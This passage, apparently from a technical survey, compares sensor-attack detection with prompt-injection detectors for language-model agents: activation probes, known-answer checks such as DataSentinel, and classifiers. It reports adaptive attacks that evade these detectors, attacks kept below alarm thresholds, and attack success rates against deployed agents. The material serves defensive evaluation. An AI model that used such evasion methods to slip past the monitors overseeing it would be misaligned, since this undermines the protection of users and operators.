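The version that probed failed less often, especially when several sensors were attacked. In the two-sensor attack, the attack on the encoder ended at 6 seconds while the attack on the inertial unit continued. Both sensors feed the speed reading, so alerts on that reading didn't show which sensor was still under attack. The version without probing kept rating the encoder as likely compromised, while the version that probed lowered that rating sooner and could use the encoder again.

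Andersson and Dán attribute the difference between the two versions to probing. But LASE-AD compares the two predictions with the new measurement only after a probe, so the version that never probes also never makes this comparison. Testing a third version that made the comparison without changing the control input would show how much the change in input contributes. With 50 runs per method, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points between two failure rates near 20% could also be due to chance.

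The probing thresholds may not suit ordinary use. At each step, the simulated attacker had a 1% chance of starting an attack on a sensor and a 1% chance of stopping one, so each sensor was under attack half the time. If the attacks were independent, at least one of the three sensors was under attack 87.5% of the time. Where attacks are rare, more of the uncertain cases would be false alarms, and different thresholds might work better.

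### Attackers outside the tests

LASE-AD assumes that the attacker can't change the control input, the detector or the rest of the software. Both predictions depend on knowing which control input the machine received. If an attacker replaced that input, the measurement might match neither prediction, or match the wrong one. Stuxnet sent false commands as well as false readings, so it would violate this assumption.

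Even an attacker limited to the sensors could try to exploit the detector by keeping errors below the alarm threshold, as in the stealthy attacks on drones. The tests used constant errors and didn't include errors designed to avoid alarms. Such an attack would produce few alerts, and LASE-AD treats steps without alerts as evidence that the sensors aren't under attack. Its estimated probability of attack would stay below the probing band, so it wouldn't probe the sensor.

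An attacker might also make an intact sensor look compromised. Suppose they alter only the camera's position reading and the inertial unit's acceleration reading. This could set off the position and speed alerts together, which raises the encoder's probability to 80% in the earlier example. LASE-AD might then switch off the encoder, the only intact sensor, and continue with the two under attack.

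## Language-model agents that check the text they read

LASE-AD can switch off a suspect sensor because other sensors measure the same machine, but an agent that reads an email usually has nothing to check it against. Agents built on language models take in most of their observations as text, through tools that open web pages, search mailboxes or read files. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. OpenAI calls this an open challenge for agent security. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a single email was enough to leak a company's internal data without the user clicking on anything.

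An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page interferes in the ordinary sense, by changing what the agent would otherwise have read. If the attacker wrote an entire email, there is no unaltered version, so the interference label records only whether the text asks the agent to do something the user didn't request. A reminder to bring a laptop to a meeting is also an instruction, but its label is 0 because it's meant for a person.

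### The change in activations after reading

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, call an agent's departure from the user's request "task drift". They look for it in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. The model first processes the user's request alone, then the request together with the external text. Each time, the detector records one layer's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) and subtracts the first set from the second:

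Δ = A(request + text) − A(request)

A linear probe turns this difference into a probability of injection:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · Δ + b)))

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b. The language model stays frozen, like the image classifier that Metzen and colleagues' detector is attached to. The subtraction gives the probe a reference point for each request, which is necessary because users can ask for almost anything. The check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write any output.

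Abdelnabi and colleagues created labelled examples by adding a second task to some paragraphs from question-answering datasets, at the beginning, middle or end. The added tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions. The test data had programming tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

On six open models, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 at the best layer tested, but only 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer. At deeper layers, the probe also separated orders from questions that belong to the text. When the clean paragraphs contained phrases such as "you may be wondering" followed by a question, its AUROC on one model rose from 0.577 at an early layer to 0.997 at a later one.

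The AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.934 on about 13,000 harder private examples with long documents, several languages and computer code, then rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. AUROC doesn't give a false alarm rate, but it can be roughly converted by assuming that the scores for clean and injected text follow bell curves of equal width. At a 1% false alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.996 would then mean catching 92% of injections, and 0.934 would mean catching 42%.

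It is less clear whether a flag means that the agent is about to obey. Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a probe that measures how far the activations move. They had a model summarise chat logs full of instructions. As they warned it more firmly to ignore those instructions, the average distance fell from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for clean text (0.55) and far below the 1.57 for injected text. This suggests that the probe responds to instructions the model is likely to follow. But in another test, distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task. Some flags must therefore be for attacks that would have failed anyway, and acting on those flags brings no benefit.

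### What a probe learns from its training data

A probe can score well without recognising injections if something else separates the two groups in its data. Kale and Vishwanath found this in probes for multi-step agents. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

In the usual test, the positive examples are the moments just after an agent reads injected text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same runs. The injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool's output longer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model.

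They then built harder comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. Adding twins and look-alikes to the training data as negatives produced an improved probe. The table shows the median share flagged across the six models, in applications the probes had trained on and in new ones.

| Text the agent has just read | Usual training, familiar | Improved training, familiar | Usual training, new | Improved training, new |
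|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attack that fooled the agent | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

The first four rows use a threshold of 0.5, and the last uses a stricter one, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. At the 0.5 threshold, the improved probe raises far fewer false alarms, but in new applications it misses 42% of the plainly worded attacks. Part of its success in familiar applications may come from recognising the attacker's bank account or email address, which AgentDojo reuses.

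The task-drift probe is less likely to rely on the position shortcut, because it compares the same conversation before and after one text is added. It could still have learned to detect an abrupt change of topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested for this by injecting a second question about the same paragraph, and the AUROC stayed at 0.999 at the best layers.

Kale and Vishwanath describe layered systems in which text flagged by a probe goes to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the whole conversation, instead of being blocked automatically. If 1% of a million tool outputs contain injections, and the probe flags 95% of these and 1% of the rest, it sends 19,400 outputs to the second check, about half of which contain injections. At one second each, these checks take about five and a half hours, compared with nearly 12 days for checking every output.

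Other tests of probes on unfamiliar data give mixed results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a classifier on a model's activations and tested it on datasets left out of the training. The classifier caught 68.2% of injections in external text at a false alarm rate of 3.5%. A language model asked to judge the same texts caught 46.0% at the same false alarm rate. The judge's results varied with the wording of its prompt, from 11% caught and 1.4% false alarms to 93% caught and 18.9% false alarms. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that probes trained in one language transferred well to another.

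### A control instruction with a known answer

Known-answer detection works from a model's output instead of its activations. The detector gives a language model a control instruction, such as repeating a random string of seven letters and ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the text to be checked. If g is the model, s the control instruction, k the secret string and x the text, the detector flags x when

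k is not in g(s + x)

The idea is that a model that fails to repeat the string has probably followed instructions in the text instead. The detection model, which takes this test, can be different from the model that acts for the user. In an application, the detector discards flagged text before the acting model reads it.

This basic version needs no labels, but it raises a false alarm when the model fails the control instruction on clean text, and it misses an injection when the model repeats the string anyway. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured false alarm rates of 1% to 10%, depending on the task. The miss rate reached 21% under an attack that optimises the wording around the injection.

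Their own detector, DataSentinel, uses a detection model that they deliberately made easier to distract. Let ℓ be the cross-entropy between the model's output and the secret string, which is large when the model is unlikely to repeat the string. Fine-tuning minimises

L = β · ℓ(clean text) − ℓ(injected text)

averaged over the training examples, where β sets how much weight clean text gets. A low value means that the model reliably repeats the string after clean text and fails to do so after injected text.

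The labels again come from inserting tasks into clean text, this time 500 examples from a summarisation dataset. Before each round of fine-tuning, the training program searches for wording that gets the inserted task past the current detector and still misleads the acting model. Metzen and colleagues hardened their image detector in a similar way. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly $0.90.

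Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. It missed at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks, and its false alarm rate was 0% on six tasks and 1% on the seventh. The false alarm rates are less certain, because the test used 35,700 injected texts but only 700 clean ones. The clean texts also came from standard language datasets, so they may not resemble the output of an agent's tools. Each check took about 1.6 seconds, while the acting model took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

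They also tried three adaptive attacks. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these on every task except sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). When the injected task was also sentiment analysis, it missed 87%. The attacker then only needs to change the model's answer, not its task, so the attack becomes an ordinary adversarial example.

That exception shows a limit of looking for instructions. Suppose an agent's task is to pay an invoice, and the attacker has replaced the account number on it. The observation is corrupted, but it contains no instruction to distract the detection model. The agent would send the money to the attacker by doing what the user asked.

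### Adaptive attacks on text detectors

DataSentinel did much worse in an independent test. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to evade known-answer detection without access to the model's weights. DataSentinel detected 1.3% to 12.7% of the attacks on six of the seven tasks, and 53.5% on the seventh, summarisation, which was the task in its training data.

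DataSentinel gave the acting model little protection. With sentiment analysis as the injected task and Claude 4 Sonnet as the acting model, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time without DataSentinel and 88.8% with it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that more training won't remove the weakness, because the method relies on the detection model following instructions in the text it checks.

They also conclude that DataSentinel's fine-tuning doesn't improve robustness, since the same model without fine-tuning flagged about 92% of the new attacks on average. But it also flagged 88% of clean texts on average (range 79% to 100%), so its flags barely distinguished attacks from clean text. Fine-tuning solved the false alarm problem, but the new attack could usually evade the fine-tuned detector.

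Those false alarm rates are far above the 1% to 10% that Liu and colleagues measured for basic known-answer detection. One possible reason is that the untuned models differ. A model that seldom follows the control instruction, even after clean text, will flag nearly everything.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of defences, 12 in all. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of them. The results were similar to those from eight years earlier, when Carlini helped defeat ten image detectors.

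Four of the 12 defences were classifiers that screen text before or after the acting model processes it. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned on labelled collections of ordinary prompts and past attacks. Google's Model Armor is proprietary. Another defence, MELON, checks the agent's behaviour by running it again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call was probably prompted by the tool outputs and not by the user, so MELON flags an injection.

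| Detector | What it checks | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Response to a control instruction | Detects 1.3% to 12.7% of attacks on six tasks, 53.5% on the seventh |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | The text | Over 90% of attacks succeed |
| PIGuard | The text | 71% of attacks succeed |
| MELON | Tool calls in a second run | 76% of attacks succeed, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

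The DataSentinel figures come from Choudhary and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues also got past DataSentinel in every case they tried. Their automated attacker could see the four text classifiers' confidence scores, which an outsider may not have. Human attackers also succeeded with less information. In a contest with more than 500 participants, they together defeated every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search defeated 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one layer of defense among several.

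A contest with a simulated email assistant gives a better idea of how hard attackers must work to get past a detector. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) received 461,640 submissions from 839 participants, who knew how the defences worked, including the task-drift probe. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, avoid detection and make the assistant send a message with the right contents.

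Text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of the attacks. A language model acting as a judge caught 99.4%, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to get past it. A judge did much worse in *When Benchmarks Lie*, but the attacks, models and prompts were different. Emails that escaped detection were less likely to make the assistant use its tool. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found a similar trade-off in Atari games.

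### What developers report about deployed agents

Anthropic publishes attack success rates with and without its safeguards. It trains its models to refuse planted instructions and uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content that enters the context window, the text a model can use at one time. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the classifiers look for commands hidden in text, images or parts of an interface, and work alongside "intervention mechanisms". Kale and Vishwanath write that Anthropic runs activation probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

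The largest reported benefit is for Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser. VentureBeat cites figures from the May 2026 system card, Anthropic's own report on the model. With extended reasoning on, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With reasoning off and safeguards on, none succeeded in any of 129 test environments.

The safeguards protected Claude Opus 4.6 much less in a February 2026 test that used a graphical interface and let the attacker try repeatedly. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

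Much of the contrast between 0.5% and 57.1% may come from how successes are counted. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.6 without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 86% of the time, but even with 200 real attempts the figure was only 78.6%. A per-attempt rate is therefore of little use for judging how often a persistent attacker would succeed, unless the developer also reports the success rate over many attempts.

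These comparisons test a set of safeguards together, so they don't isolate the detector's effect. A low attack success rate may also come mainly from the model itself. Without safeguards, attacks in the browser test succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 5.9% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Only a matching test without safeguards would show how much of that result is due to detection. Zero successes in 129 random trials would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

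Anthropic has described a 1% attack success rate against its browser agent as a "meaningful risk". It measured that rate using an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. Readers therefore can't use the two companies' figures to tell whose agent is safer.

Outsiders have run fewer tests. The security company Gray Swan found that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, but these rates are little evidence of how well the models' detectors work. Researchers at Lasso more directly tested BrowseSafe, an open detector that Perplexity released for AI browsers. *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they got past it 36% of the time within hours, using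 standard techniques. Lasso is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps.

### False alarms on ordinary tasks

A detector can keep attack success low by blocking nearly everything, so an evaluation also needs to measure how the detector affects ordinary work. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Meta's original PromptGuard missed none of the optimised attacks but flagged 60% to 100% of the clean texts.

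*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often detectors flag harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, and how many tasks they would stop if each flag ended the task.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Ordinary tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |

The last column is higher because an agent reads several outputs per task, and each one can set off a false alarm. The results are consistent with about three outputs per task. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Meta's original detector, flagged 0.6% and 0.0% of outputs. A low false alarm rate doesn't by itself make a detector good, because a detector that never flags anything also scores 0%.

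Tests on ordinary prose don't predict how often a detector will raise false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 66.9% of the outputs in a second agent benchmark, where tools return structured data. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms on the outputs of the agent's own tools.

*PIArena* (2026) tested defences on several agent benchmarks and found that they either made the agent less useful or failed to stop enough attacks. The disruption caused by a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to a flag. Suppose a detector has a 1% false alarm rate and an agent reads 50 harmless outputs during a long task. If false alarms are independent, 39% of such tasks will have at least one. If each flag ends the task, the agent will fail more than a third of these tasks. If a flag only triggers a one-second check by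 another model, and that model recognises the text as harmless, most users would hardly notice.
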